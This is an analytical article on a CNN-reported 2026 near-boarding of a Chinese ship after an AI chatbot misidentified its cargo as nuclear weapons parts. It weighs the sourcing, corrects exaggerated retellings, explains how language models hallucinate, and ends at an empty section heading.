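# The planned US boarding of a Chinese vessel in spring 2026 and its last-minute halt

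## What was the US military doing at sea near Iran in spring 2026?

In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. An analyst had produced the false report with the help of an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Officials discovered the mistake and called off the operation when military aircraft were already in the air. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the episode on 18 September 2026 in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Nearly all public information about it comes from that article and its unnamed sources.

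For much of spring 2026, stopping merchant ships near Iran was daily work for the US Navy, though it had not been when the war began.

### From the first strikes to the blockade

The United States and Israel began the war on 28 February 2026 with surprise airstrikes on Iranian military and government sites. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other officials. Iran retaliated by firing missiles and drones at Israel, US bases and US-allied countries in the region, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Persian Gulf. About a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade went through the strait before the war, so the closure caused a fuel crisis well outside the region. On 19 March the US began an air campaign against Iranian naval vessels and drones to force the strait open.

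Pakistan brokered a two-week ceasefire, which took effect on 8 April. Talks in Islamabad on 11 and 12 April ended without a deal, and the United States turned from bombing to economic pressure. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American forces in the Middle East, announced in *U.S. to Blockade Ships Entering or Exiting Iranian Ports* (2026) that it would close Iran's ports to shipping from 10 a.m. Eastern time on 13 April. A blockade is a declared wartime closure of an enemy's ports or coast to the ships of all nations. President Donald Trump had first spoken of stopping every ship that tried to enter or leave the Strait of Hormuz, but CENTCOM stopped only ships going to or from Iranian ports, whatever their nationality, and let ships travelling to and from other countries pass through.

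On 21 April Trump extended the ceasefire but kept the blockade in place, so both were in force for the rest of the spring. Finley, Toropin and Barrow (2026), in *U.S. forces board a sanctioned oil tanker 'without incident'*, reported for the Associated Press that people disagreed about whether the two were compatible. Iran's foreign minister called the blockade a breach of the ceasefire. Michael O'Hanlon, a defense analyst at the Brookings Institution, thought the US had only agreed to stop dropping bombs. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, pointed out that nobody had written the terms down.

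The ceasefire was patchy. In early May the US tried for a day to escort merchant ships through the strait, and on 7 May it bombed sites in southern Iran after Iranian forces targeted US warships. Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum to end the war on 17 June, and CENTCOM lifted the blockade the next day. Fighting resumed on 8 July, and CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces to Resume Naval Blockade Against Iran* (2026) announced a second blockade starting 14 July.

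### What the Navy was looking for

Three days into the first blockade, the Navy claimed much wider powers in a notice to shipping dated 16 April. The Joint Maritime Information Center, which passes security warnings to merchant ships, circulated the notice as an advisory (JMIC, 2026). Under it, US forces could board and search all Iranian vessels, all vessels under active US sanctions, and any vessel they suspected of carrying contraband, "regardless of location". A blockade covers only traffic to and from a particular coast, but the notice applied to ships anywhere outside neutral territory. US forces could board a ship solely because they suspected it of carrying contraband, even if it was not under sanctions and had no link to Iran's own fleet.

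The Navy defined contraband as goods on their way to an enemy that "may be susceptible to use in armed conflict". The notice divided them into two classes. Absolute contraband was obviously military material, which gCaptain's *U.S. Expands Iran Blockade with Global Boarding Powers* summarizes as weapons, ammunition, military vehicles and aircraft, naval systems and military electronics. Conditional contraband was everything else that might help Iran's military operations. USNI News' *U.S. Expands Search for Contraband as Iranian Blockade Continues* (2026) lists crude oil, metals, machinery and nuclear material in this class.

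Parts for a nuclear weapons program could fall under several of these entries. A component for a uranium centrifuge, for example, is machinery and not nuclear material in the usual sense. Whichever entry applied, US officers could have searched a ship under the notice if they believed it was taking such parts to Iran.

The shipping newspaper Lloyd's List judged the list so broad that it amounted to a total maritime embargo on Iran. That seems fair, because ordinary cargo ships carry steel, aluminum and machinery, and listing those goods gives a navy grounds to investigate almost any freighter bound for an Iranian port.

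### How many ships

CENTCOM published running totals of "redirected" and "disabled" ships. A ship counted as redirected if its crew obeyed an order to change course. It counted as disabled if US forces fired on it to make it stop, using deck guns or missiles from aircraft, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy lifts blockade, will keep ships around the Strait of Hormuz*.

The Navy turned back 14 ships in the first 72 hours of the blockade, Lin reported for the data company S&P Global. By 13 May, a month in, US forces had redirected 67 ships, disabled four, and let 15 more through because they carried humanitarian aid, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Blockade Against Iran* (2026). Ten days later, CENTCOM's *U.S. Blockade of Iran Reaches Milestone of Redirecting 100 Ships* (2026) reported 100 ships redirected and 26 aid ships allowed through. It also said the force included more than 15,000 personnel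 and over 200 aircraft and warships, including two carrier strike groups. On 2 June, CENTCOM (2026) reported 122 ships redirected and six disabled. The last count before the blockade ended, from 14 June, was 142 redirected and nine disabled, according to Shafaq News' *US lifts naval blockade on Iranian ports* (2026).

That is a little over two redirected ships a day. Boardings, in which armed personnel go onto a ship to inspect, search or seize it, were far rarer. When Marines boarded a merchant vessel called the Blue Star III in late April, the Associated Press counted it as at least the fourth boarding since the blockade began. CENTCOM had intercepted about 30 ships by then. Most crews followed radio instructions, so the planned boarding of the Chinese ship would have been unusual even at the busiest point of the blockade.

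These figures from the command are better evidence of what US forces did than of how well the blockade worked. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said in May that his forces were allowing "zero trade" into and out of Iranian ports. But ship-tracking data for the first week showed at least 26 vessels getting past the blockade line in either direction.

### Why the traffic was hard to sort

Salvatore Mercogliano, a shipping expert at Campbell University, gave the Associated Press several reasons why ships got past the Navy. The Navy had a great many ships to screen, and some ships sent false positions over the transponders that merchant ships use to broadcast their identity and location. Ships could also travel through Pakistan's territorial waters, where the Navy's claimed right of capture did not apply because Pakistan was neutral.

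Even an accurate transponder signal did not prove where a ship was going, because for most of a voyage through the Gulf of Oman, a freighter bound for Oman looks much like one bound for Iran. Marines searched the Blue Star III, which had left a Pakistani port for Sohar, in Oman, and let it go once they were satisfied that it would not call at an Iranian port.

Cargo was even harder to identify, because crews on destroyers and patrol aircraft cannot see into closed holds or shipping containers. The usual starting point is the manifest, which lists a ship's cargo, but anyone smuggling weapons parts has reason to mislabel them. Even an accurate entry can be ambiguous, since "machine parts" could describe equipment for a dairy or an enrichment plant.

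Shippers of humanitarian aid needed permission to cross the line. A second advisory, from JMIC (2026), listed the information they had to send, including the ship's present and former names, permanent identification number, flag, position and the group that owned it. For ships that didn't ask for permission, the US military had to gather this kind of information itself, mainly from two kinds of material.

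Open-source intelligence is drawn from publicly available information, which for a merchant ship can mean transponder tracks, commercial satellite images, port records and company registers. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and is usually classified. In principle the two complement each other, because public data can show where a ship has been and an intercepted message may reveal what somebody thinks is on it. Both kinds went into the false report, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), which summarizes CNN's article.

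By this point in the war, AI was a normal tool for handling such data. Lyngaas reported in May, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, that the US military had used AI more in the Iran war than in any earlier conflict, feeding satellite data and signals intelligence into software from contractors such as Palantir. The article is about choosing targets for airstrikes and is not evidence that the Navy used AI to screen ships for the blockade. But it does make an analyst's decision to ask a chatbot about a ship less surprising than it might have been a few years earlier.

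### Why Chinese ships drew attention

In the years before the war, China bought the great majority of Iran's exported crude, much of it carried on tankers that disguised where the oil came from. The sea route for that trade runs past India and through Southeast Asia, and Lin noted that the wider powers of 16 April put the focus on Iranian crude in Southeast Asian waters. US forces seized their second Iran-linked ship, the tanker Tifani, in the Bay of Bengal. It was already under sanctions for smuggling Iranian oil in Asia.

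Chinese ships also had better access than most. In late March, Iran began letting some vessels through the strait for up to $2 million each. It also let through some ships owned by China and a handful of other countries. With so much other traffic stopped, a merchant ship still moving in those waters was more likely than usual to be Chinese.

The US was also suspicious of cargo bound for Iran. In 2025 the Treasury Department imposed sanctions on companies in China that it accused of supplying Iran with ingredients for missile fuel, and on 8 April 2026 Trump threatened a 50 percent tariff on any country that supplied Iran with weapons. An officer who read that a Chinese ship was carrying weapons parts toward the war would have had no particular reason to find the claim absurd. But this general suspicion was not evidence about any one ship, and missile fuel is very different from components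 of a nuclear weapon.

It is unclear how many of the ships that US forces stopped were Chinese. On 20 May, when the count stood at 90, CENTCOM did not give the ships' nationalities or cargoes, as Shafaq News' *CENTCOM* (2026) noted.

The phrase "a Chinese ship" in CNN's opening lines could mean a ship registered in China or a Chinese-owned ship under another country's flag. A ship's flag state is the country that registers it, and that country's law governs the ship on the high seas. The owner may live elsewhere, and the flag may be open to challenge. The Tifani, for example, flew the flag of Botswana, which has no coast, and the Pentagon treated it as stateless.

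### The two commands

The US military divides most of the world among regional commands. CENTCOM, based in Tampa, Florida, is responsible for the Middle East. Under Cooper, it ran both the air war against Iran and the blockade. It would normally handle a boarding in Middle Eastern waters.

The false report seems to have come from elsewhere. Schuler describes its author as a "Special Operations Command analyst" and adds that US Special Operations Command Pacific (SOCPAC) did not respond to CNN's request for comment, which suggests that the analyst worked there. SOCPAC is based in Hawaii and directs US special operations forces in Asia and the Pacific. It belongs to Indo-Pacific Command, CENTCOM's counterpart for that region.

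No public account explains why an analyst in a Pacific command wrote about a ship in the Middle East, but there is a plausible reason. Finley and colleagues reported that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters on 16 April that forces outside CENTCOM's area would also pursue ships trying to give Iran material support, and that he singled out the Pacific. A ship sailing from China to the Gulf spends most of its voyage in Indo-Pacific Command's area, so analysts there could well have been following it before it reached CENTCOM's. This explanation works best if the analyst wrote the report after the middle of April, but nobody has said when it was written.

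### Where the event could fall

Lillis and Cohen date the false report only to "this spring in the midst of the war with Iran". That could mean any of three stages:

- the open fighting, which lasted until 7 April
- the first days of the ceasefire, from 8 April to the morning of 13 April, when there was no blockade yet
- the blockade, from 13 April until 18 June, with the contraband notice in force from 16 April.

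The phrase "the height of the Iran conflict" in The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (2026) suggests that the event happened in March, but it is probably a loose paraphrase, because the article retells CNN's report and adds no evidence about the date.

How the planned boarding should be judged depends on its date. A boarding in March would have taken place during active fighting, before the US had told merchant ships that it would search them for contraband. By May, US forces had the ships, aircraft and published rules in place and had already boarded several vessels.

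## What did CNN's sources say happened, and how well is it supported?

The false report circulated across the US military. It "immediately set off alarm bells", Lillis and Cohen wrote, and the military made plans to intercept the ship. Armed personnel prepared to board it, and military planes were in the air. Just before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report and found the chatbot's mistake about the cargo. The operation stopped before anyone boarded the ship.

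CNN reported the events in roughly this order but gave no times. "Just before" could mean ten minutes or most of a day, and the planes may have taken off before or after the boarding team began preparing.

CNN reported that planes "were in the air", which does not establish that they took off because of the ship. Schuler, who summarized the article for gCaptain, went further and wrote that the military had already sent aircraft up. The force enforcing the blockade was large enough that some planes were in the air every day, so the detail matters only if commanders had assigned those particular planes to the operation. That is the natural reading, and surely the one CNN intended.

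### Who vouched for each step

All of CNN's sources for the episode were anonymous, and they did not all support the same claims. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduced the key paragraphs of CNN's article a day after it was published, which show how many people supported each claim.

| Step | Who told CNN | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
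| The false report circulates | No number given | The date, and who received it |
| The military plans to intercept the ship | Four sources | Who ordered it, and which forces took part |
| Armed personnel prepare to board | Two of the four | Their unit, number and location |
| Planes are in the air | One of those two, plus "another source" | Their type, number and task |
| Officials look deeper and find the error | No number given | Who they were, and what made them look |
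| Officials call the operation off | No number given | Who gave the order, and how late |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source | The person's job |

Four sources is a respectable number for a story about a secret operation, but the plans to intercept the vessel are the only part all four vouched for. Fewer supported the details that make the story alarming.

The number of sources is also unclear. CNN attributed its information about the planes to one of the two people who had described the armed personnel and to "another source familiar with the incident", who could be one of the original four sources or a fifth. A fifth seems slightly more likely, because "another of the sources" would have been the obvious wording for one of the four, but reporters don't always choose these phrases so carefully.

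The answer makes little difference to the strength of the evidence, because either way two people supported the detail about the armed personnel and two supported the detail about the planes. One person supported both, so there were three sources in all.

The remaining sources didn't necessarily disagree, because people know about different parts of an operation. An intelligence officer might know that the report was wrong and that commanders had acted on it, without knowing whether a boarding team had started loading its weapons.

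A bigger problem is that "familiar with the episode" doesn't tell us how the sources knew what they knew. The phrase could describe somebody who was in the operations room that day or somebody who read an internal summary in August. The false report had circulated widely, so many people could have heard about its failure secondhand. If several of the sources had read the same internal account, they would all have repeated any mistakes in it, and four sources would be little better evidence than one.

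The case for blaming AI depends on the recheck, but CNN's sentence about officials digging deeper into the report has no attribution. The information probably came from some of the same four people, since the article's headline ends with "sources say". But readers cannot tell whether one person or all four knew that a chatbot was at fault.

The two most quoted phrases, "entirely false" and "almost started a war", came from a single source. The first is compatible with CNN's admission that it could not find out what the ship was carrying, because the source may have known what the cargo was and declined to tell CNN, or may have known only that it was not nuclear. The second is the source's opinion about what would have happened next. CNN added, without attributing the judgment to anyone, that any US operation against a Chinese vessel could have escalated into armed conflict.

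### What nobody has disclosed

The missing facts include most of what an outsider would need to look into the story:

- the date, beyond "this spring", and the place, beyond "the Middle East"
- the ship's name, type, owner, flag and destination
- the real cargo
- the unit that was preparing to board, and the type of aircraft
- who ordered the operation, and who stopped it.

CNN said it had tried and failed to learn what the cargo was. It may know more than it printed about the other items. An exact date or a unit's name would help the Pentagon work out who had talked to reporters, so a careful editor might well leave both out.

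The omissions still make the story harder to check. If the ship's name and the date were public, anyone with access to ship-tracking data could check its transponder track to see whether it slowed down, changed course or had a US warship close by. Without those details, only people with access to military records can check the story, and outsiders would find it just as hard to expose an invented or badly garbled version.

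CNN's opening lines describe the supposed cargo as parts of "a nuclear weapons program" without saying whose. The wartime setting makes Iran the obvious guess, and the planned boarding makes most sense if commanders believed the parts were going there. But CNN did not report where the ship was bound, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) pointed out. The destination also matters because, under the contraband notice of 16 April, a ship bound for Iran would have been in a very different position from one bound for, say, Pakistan.

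The analyst's command is also uncertain. CNN referred to "a special operations command analyst", which is in lower case in Slashdot's excerpt and could describe several US commands. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) places the analyst at Special Operations Command, the headquarters over all US special operations forces, and attributes only the underlying information to SOCPAC. Three US senators later wrote that SOCPAC had distributed the intelligence. The best guess is still that the analyst worked at SOCPAC, which would fit all of these accounts, but nobody has confirmed it.

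The chatbot the analyst used has not been publicly identified. According to Ynet, CNN could not establish whether it was a commercial product or one built for the government. A former senior US official told CNN that the government's internal tools were not necessarily very different from commercial ones, but that official was describing the technology in general, so the comment does not corroborate the account of the episode.

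### Did anyone else confirm the story?

No other outlet appears to have confirmed CNN's account. The story spread quickly, but every version is based on CNN's report. Schuler's summary went up about two and a half hours after a local station posted CNN's article. Within three and a half hours, Singapore's Straits Times had a version from the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP), which credits CNN for every detail of the episode.

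The story appeared in several places that weekend, but they all relied on CNN's reporting. For example, *AI差点引爆中美冲突* ("Did AI almost set off a conflict between China and the US?", 2026), a post on the Chinese web portal Sina, lists another Chinese news outlet as its source, and its text cites the newspaper Global Times, which was citing CNN.

AFP contacted CENTCOM, which did not respond in the few hours before AFP published its story. The Pentagon and SOCPAC did not respond to CNN's requests for comment.

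This kind of silence is weak evidence either way. A command has good reason not to discuss a classified report or a canceled operation, even when a news story is partly wrong, because correcting one detail tends to confirm the others.

On the other hand, the Pentagon had a strong motive to deny the story if it could. China's president, Xi Jinping, was due in Washington on 24 September, six days after CNN published, as The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* noted. A report that US forces had almost boarded a Chinese ship by mistake was awkward to leave undenied just before his visit. A one-line denial would have been easy if nothing like that had happened, so the lack of one counts slightly in CNN's favor.

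The basic story is probably true. At least four people told CNN that the military had planned an interception because of the report, and nobody has publicly contradicted them. It is also plausible, since US forces were stopping ships in the region for much of that spring. The evidence about how close the boarding came to happening is weaker. It comes from two overlapping pairs of anonymous sources, and CNN has published no document, image or ship's name that would let anyone check their accounts.

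### Washington and Beijing

The clearest official reaction came from Congress, where three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their letter at length. The letter was public within two days of CNN's article, since Sommer (2026) had reposted an account of it from Aaron Parnas's newsletter by 20 September.

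The senators asked that inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government departments, get unrestricted access to investigate the planned boarding and a US strike in Minab, Iran. In the Minab strike, an AI targeting system had reportedly relied on outdated map data. The strike hit a school and killed nearly 200 people, according to the Parnas newsletter. The senators also asked whether the military had kept other serious AI targeting failures from the public.

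Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, Reed holds the same rank on the Armed Services Committee, and Coons leads the Democrats on the panel that handles the defense budget. Senators in these posts can see a good deal of classified material, but that access alone does not make their letter a second confirmation.

The senators' wording doesn't support that. They based their concern on a single "public report" about the boarding and attributed the operation to "potential AI-hallucination". A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Later in the letter they called both cases "potential mistakes". They may have heard more in private that they couldn't put in a public letter, or they may have learned of the episode from CNN. IANS observed that nothing the senators released independently established either failure.

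The senators also had a political incentive to present the episode as fact, which makes their cautious wording more notable. In the same letter, they criticized the Trump administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 directive on the use of AI in national security. They also attacked a Pentagon strategy that, in their view, treats governance as an obstacle to adopting AI faster.

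An inspector general could fill in most of the missing details by reading the false report, interviewing the analyst, and checking the orders and flight records for that day. IANS reported the request on 22 September, and neither Hegseth nor Clayton appears to have answered it publicly by then. No one appears to have announced an investigation either, though inspectors general often work for months before publishing anything.

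China's foreign ministry does not seem to have made a statement about the ship. The closest thing to a Chinese response is *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times. It retold CNN's story and quoted two Chinese analysts but no official. Shen Yi, who studies internet governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, said that the two countries needed ways to keep technical failures from turning into security crises, and that they could do this without sharing algorithms or military models. Tian Feng, formerly of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, recommended the old intelligence practice of checking a claim against several sources.

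This was mild for a newspaper that often criticizes Washington sharply. The editors may have wanted to avoid a quarrel four days before Xi's visit, though that is a guess. Feng's article does not identify the ship or indicate that the Chinese government knew about the planned boarding beforehand. Chinese authorities could in theory supply some of the missing facts by asking Chinese shipowners whether US forces had hailed or followed any of their vessels that spring. But if the operation stopped before anyone approached the ship, its crew may not have noticed anything.

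### Mistakes in the retellings

Many later accounts exaggerated what CNN's sources said, most often by describing the planned boarding as an attack. *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026), an article on the technology site Engadget, carried a summary in which the US "nearly attacked" the ship. The newsletter that Sommer reposted described a near "military strike". The Indian Hindi-language newspaper Jagran ran a headline describing the US as preparing an attack.

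CNN's sources described plans to intercept and board the vessel. Calling this a planned strike would overstate it, because a strike damages or sinks a ship, while the purpose of a boarding is to put people on it, even if it can turn violent. Ynet said in its headline that the US was about to "seize" the vessel, which also goes further than CNN's sources did. Armed personnel might have searched the ship and let it go, as the Marines did with the Blue Star III in April.

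Other accounts also misreported how many of CNN's sources supported each detail. The errors are small, but each makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Ynet credited all four sources with the details about armed personnel and aircraft, when CNN had two for each. The Jerusalem Post attributed the planes to "the two other sources", which implies that a separate pair supported each detail, when one person had vouched for both. Only one source spoke of almost starting a war, but *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) attributed the remark to "insiders", and Feng attributed it to "CNN's sources".

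Ornedo's article also blamed the near miss on Hegseth's policy, as its title suggests. Hegseth released a strategy in January 2026 to speed up the military's use of AI, and CNN discussed it as background. It is reasonable to suspect that pressure to use AI made a mistake like this more likely, but nobody has shown that the analyst was using a tool provided by the strategy or following any instruction in it.

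CNN reported "planes", without giving a type. They could just as well have been patrol or surveillance aircraft as fighter jets, though readers might picture fighters because The Straits Times illustrated its story with two F/A-18 Super Hornets taking off from an aircraft carrier in March. Schuler and Ynet wrote "aircraft", which includes helicopters. A helicopter can carry a boarding team to a ship and lower it onto the deck, which a patrol plane cannot do. If CNN chose its word carefully, the aircraft overhead were not carrying the people who would have boarded.

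Calling the tool a "Pentagon chatbot" would also be a mistake, because CNN could not tell who had made it. The Maritime Executive came close to this mistake with "an AI intel program", which suggests software built for intelligence work. The analyst may have used such software or an ordinary commercial assistant. The word "fake" in Slashdot's headline could also mislead, because it hints at deliberate deception, and no source has suggested that the analyst knew the claim was false.

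The Jerusalem Post credited a special operations analyst with discovering that the report was AI-generated. This reverses the roles in CNN's account, in which the analyst had put the report together and officials found the problem. The Post's article also wrongly placed the incident in the run-up to Xi's visit. That was when CNN disclosed the planned boarding, at least three months after the incident.

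The Maritime Executive added that the Chinese ship continued on its commercial voyage after officials halted the operation. This may be correct, since the ship would be expected to continue if nobody had stopped it, but the magazine gave no separate source and may have inferred it.

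## How did a false cargo claim set a boarding in motion?

The false report started when an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The analyst then used AI again to write up the chatbot's answer as a standard intelligence report, which circulated in the military.

### The question and the answer

Summaries of CNN's article differ on what the analyst gave the chatbot. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), the analyst asked it to analyze the manifest itself. According to TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*, the analyst asked it to assess intelligence from SOCPAC about the manifest. Schuler and The Maritime Executive also refer to intelligence related to the manifest, so TechSpot's version is probably closer to what CNN wrote.

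The analyst could have caught the mistake more easily with the manifest itself, because checking a chatbot's answer against it takes only a few minutes. Intelligence about a manifest might be no more than an intercepted message that mentions two or three items, in which case the analyst may have had no list to check.

The chatbot "fused together open-source intelligence with secret signals intelligence in government holdings", according to CNN, as quoted by Raw Story. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was commercial or government-built, but it seems more likely that it ran on a classified network, where it could have searched the government's files directly. An ordinary commercial chatbot has no access to secret intercepts, so the analyst would have had to paste them in, which would be a serious security breach.

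TechSpot reports that an official told CNN a government chatbot would probably be a copy of a commercial product with government intelligence added. If so, it could hallucinate for the same reasons as the commercial model it is based on.

As of March 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only large AI model that had operated on the Defense Department's classified systems, according to CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*. The Pentagon had just ordered Anthropic's products removed within six months, and OpenAI's chief executive had written about the use of his company's models on the classified network. An analyst may therefore have had other options by April or May, so the chatbot may not have been Claude.

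### How a language model can misread a cargo

Nobody has published the analyst's question, the chatbot's answer or the documents behind it, so the exact cause of the mistake is unknown. The explanation below covers how such mistakes can happen in general and may not apply to this ship.

A language model produces text by repeatedly adding a likely continuation of the text so far. When a chatbot is connected to a database, software first searches for documents that seem to match the question and adds them to the model's input. The answer will usually be fluent whether or not those documents settle the question. If they don't, the model may reply that the evidence is insufficient, or it may fill the gap with something plausible.

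Many manifests describe cargo vaguely. The carrier normally copies the shipper's description without opening the container, which is why shipping documents often include the phrase "said to contain". Translation and abbreviation can remove more detail before an entry reaches an English-language intelligence file.

Customs codes are more precise but easy to confuse. Most countries use the Harmonized System, in which six digits identify a type of product. Code 8421.19 covers many ordinary centrifuges, including those in medical laboratories. Code 8401.20 covers machinery for separating isotopes, the process used to enrich uranium. A language model that doesn't look a code up in a reference table can give it the wrong meaning, and the wording of its answer wouldn't reveal the mistake.

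Even an accurate description of goods may not show what they are for. Vacuum pumps, frequency converters, carbon fiber and high-strength aluminum all have uses in uranium enrichment, but they are far more commonly used in ordinary industry. Human experts have misjudged the purpose of such goods without AI. In 2002, the CIA judged that aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for uranium centrifuges. Specialists at the US Energy Department disagreed, and the tubes turned out to be for artillery rockets.

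Combining sources can also introduce errors. Suppose a port record shows that a ship is carrying pumps, and an intercepted message about a different shipment mentions a nuclear customer. If the search returns both documents, the model can combine them into a false claim that appears in neither, even if both are accurate. This error is easier to make when two ships have similar names or when one ship has changed its name.

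The wording of the question also affects the answer. If an analyst asks whether a cargo could support a nuclear weapons program, the answer will often be yes, because many industrial goods could.

Real shipments of nuclear weapons parts are also extremely rare, which makes false alarms hard to avoid. If one in 10,000 shipments of industrial equipment contained such parts, a tool that always caught it and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the others would flag about 101 shipments, 100 of them wrongly. Somebody already had intelligence about the Chinese ship, so the odds that the claim about its cargo was true were presumably better than 1 in 101. Still, a claim this unusual needs evidence from something other than the tool that produced it.

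### What the report format could hide

As far as anyone has reported, the second use of AI only changed how the claim was presented, but that may have done as much damage as the original error. In a chat window, the claim was visibly a chatbot's answer. Schuler observed that the familiar format of a standard report apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

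US intelligence agencies have rules meant to keep a report from seeming more reliable than its evidence warrants. In 2004, after the failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons, Congress required common standards for analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence set them out in 2007 in Intelligence Community Directive 203, on analysis, and Directive 206, on sourcing, and revised both in 2015.

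Under Directive 203, analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from their own assumptions and judgments, and consider alternative explanations. The directive also defines probability words by numerical range. For example, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99 percent. Confidence is separate from probability and depends on the quality of the evidence, and analysts may not state both in the same sentence. Directive 206 requires analytic reports to cite their sources and describe anything that affects a source's reliability.

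Nobody outside the government has seen the false report, so it is unclear which of these requirements it met. But AI-written text can appear to meet all of them:

| Requirement | What it would have meant for this ship | How AI-written text can hide a gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cite and describe sources | List each intercept and public record that bore on the cargo | A citation leads to a real document that doesn't support the claim |
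| Explain uncertainty | Estimate how probable it was that the parts were nuclear, and how good the evidence was | "Likely" appears because such reports often use the word, though nobody estimated a probability |
| Separate evidence from judgment | Give the description of the cargo, then the reasons for thinking it meant nuclear parts | An inference reads like an observed fact |
| Consider alternatives | Examine ordinary industrial uses for the same goods | The text mentions an alternative that nobody has looked into |

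Before language models, an analyst needed some knowledge of the sources to write a convincing paragraph about them, so a polished report was modest evidence that somebody had done the work. It no longer is, because a chatbot can write the same paragraph in seconds for an analyst who has never opened the documents.

The two directives may not have applied in full. They bind the agencies of the intelligence community and mainly concern finished analysis, and CNN's phrase "a standard intelligence report" doesn't specify the kind of document. The military also has formats for raw reporting, which passes on a source's information with little analysis. If the analyst used one of those, readers could have assumed that an informant or an intercept had identified the cargo directly, and it would have been even harder to tell that a chatbot had inferred it.

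Supervisors normally review analysis before an office releases it. No public account mentions such a review of the false report or explains how the claim would have passed one.

### From Hawaii to the Middle East

Little is known about how the report got from the analyst to the people planning the boarding. If the analyst worked at SOCPAC, as seems likely, the urgent claim about a ship in CENTCOM's area came from a headquarters in Hawaii. That is odd, because CENTCOM's own intelligence staff or Special Operations Command Central, the headquarters for US special operations forces in the Middle East, would normally be the first to notice a suspicious ship near Iran.

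SOCPAC's analysts may have followed the ship from Asia, but a recent operation could also explain the interest. Late in 2025, US special forces boarded a vessel in the Indian Ocean, much of which is in Indo-Pacific Command's area. They removed Chinese-made components that officials believed were for Iran's missile program, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in a personal newsletter, Brittiney V's *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (2026). That operation gave analysts in the Pacific good reason to watch for similar cargoes, even if the false report predated General Caine's announcement in April.

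Accounts of the next step are vague. Raw Story wrote that the report went up the chain of command, while Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) says it circulated within the military. SOCPAC's chain of command does not lead to CENTCOM. If CENTCOM was in charge of the operation, either someone must have sent it the report or its staff must have found the report in a shared system.

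It is unknown whether anyone at CENTCOM read the underlying intercepts, wrote a separate assessment or called the analyst. The time difference would have made contact harder, since Hawaii is 13 hours behind Bahrain, where the US Navy has its regional headquarters. When it is 8 a.m. in Bahrain, it is 7 p.m. the previous day in Hawaii.

Passing a claim between commands can also make it look stronger. If CENTCOM's staff had repeated SOCPAC's finding in a report, someone reading both could have mistaken the second for independent confirmation. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting, and knew of the problem long before chatbots. There is no evidence that it happened here, but Directive 206's citation rules should help readers spot it if the citations lead back to the original documents.

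### The January 2026 strategy and the missing standard

The analyst worked in a military that was urging its people to use AI. In January 2026, Hegseth released an Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force. According to Schuler, it covers decision support from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it. The Jerusalem Post reported that, under the memo announcing the strategy, the department's three million civilian and military personnel would get leading AI models "at all classification levels". In a speech, Hegseth promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers".

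The Pentagon kept its 2020 responsible-AI principles alongside the new strategy. They require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, among other things. Traceability means that personnel understand a system well enough to audit its methods and data. Applied strictly, this requirement would have let a reader trace the cargo claim back to particular documents. But the principles don't specify who must check a chatbot's answer, or against what, before a report goes out.

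A better-known Pentagon directive, from 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lyngaas pointed out that it leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. The directive also applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, not to a chatbot that summarizes cargo records. The boarding was planned because an analyst chose to send the report and officers chose to act on it, but keeping humans in charge of the use of force does little good if they have been given false information.

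CNN found that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Schuler wrote that organizations use different systems and safety procedures. This matters most when a report moves between commands, because the recipients may not know what checks the sender made, or even that the sender used AI.

Directives 203 and 206, where they apply, still cover a claim no matter what software helped produce it. But the 2015 versions were written seven years before ChatGPT was released, and a requirement to cite sources does not settle whether an analyst must open every document a model cites or tell readers that a model wrote the text.

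A Pentagon official told CNN in a statement that responsibility for the lawful use of AI "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", according to Lyngaas. This general position helps determine who is at fault after a mistake, but it doesn't give analysts a procedure for preventing one.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon has changed its rules since CNN published its article in September 2026, and any new instructions to intelligence analysts could well be classified. Some of the tools may have changed, because the six-month deadline for removing Anthropic's products fell around the same time.

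### The argument over speed

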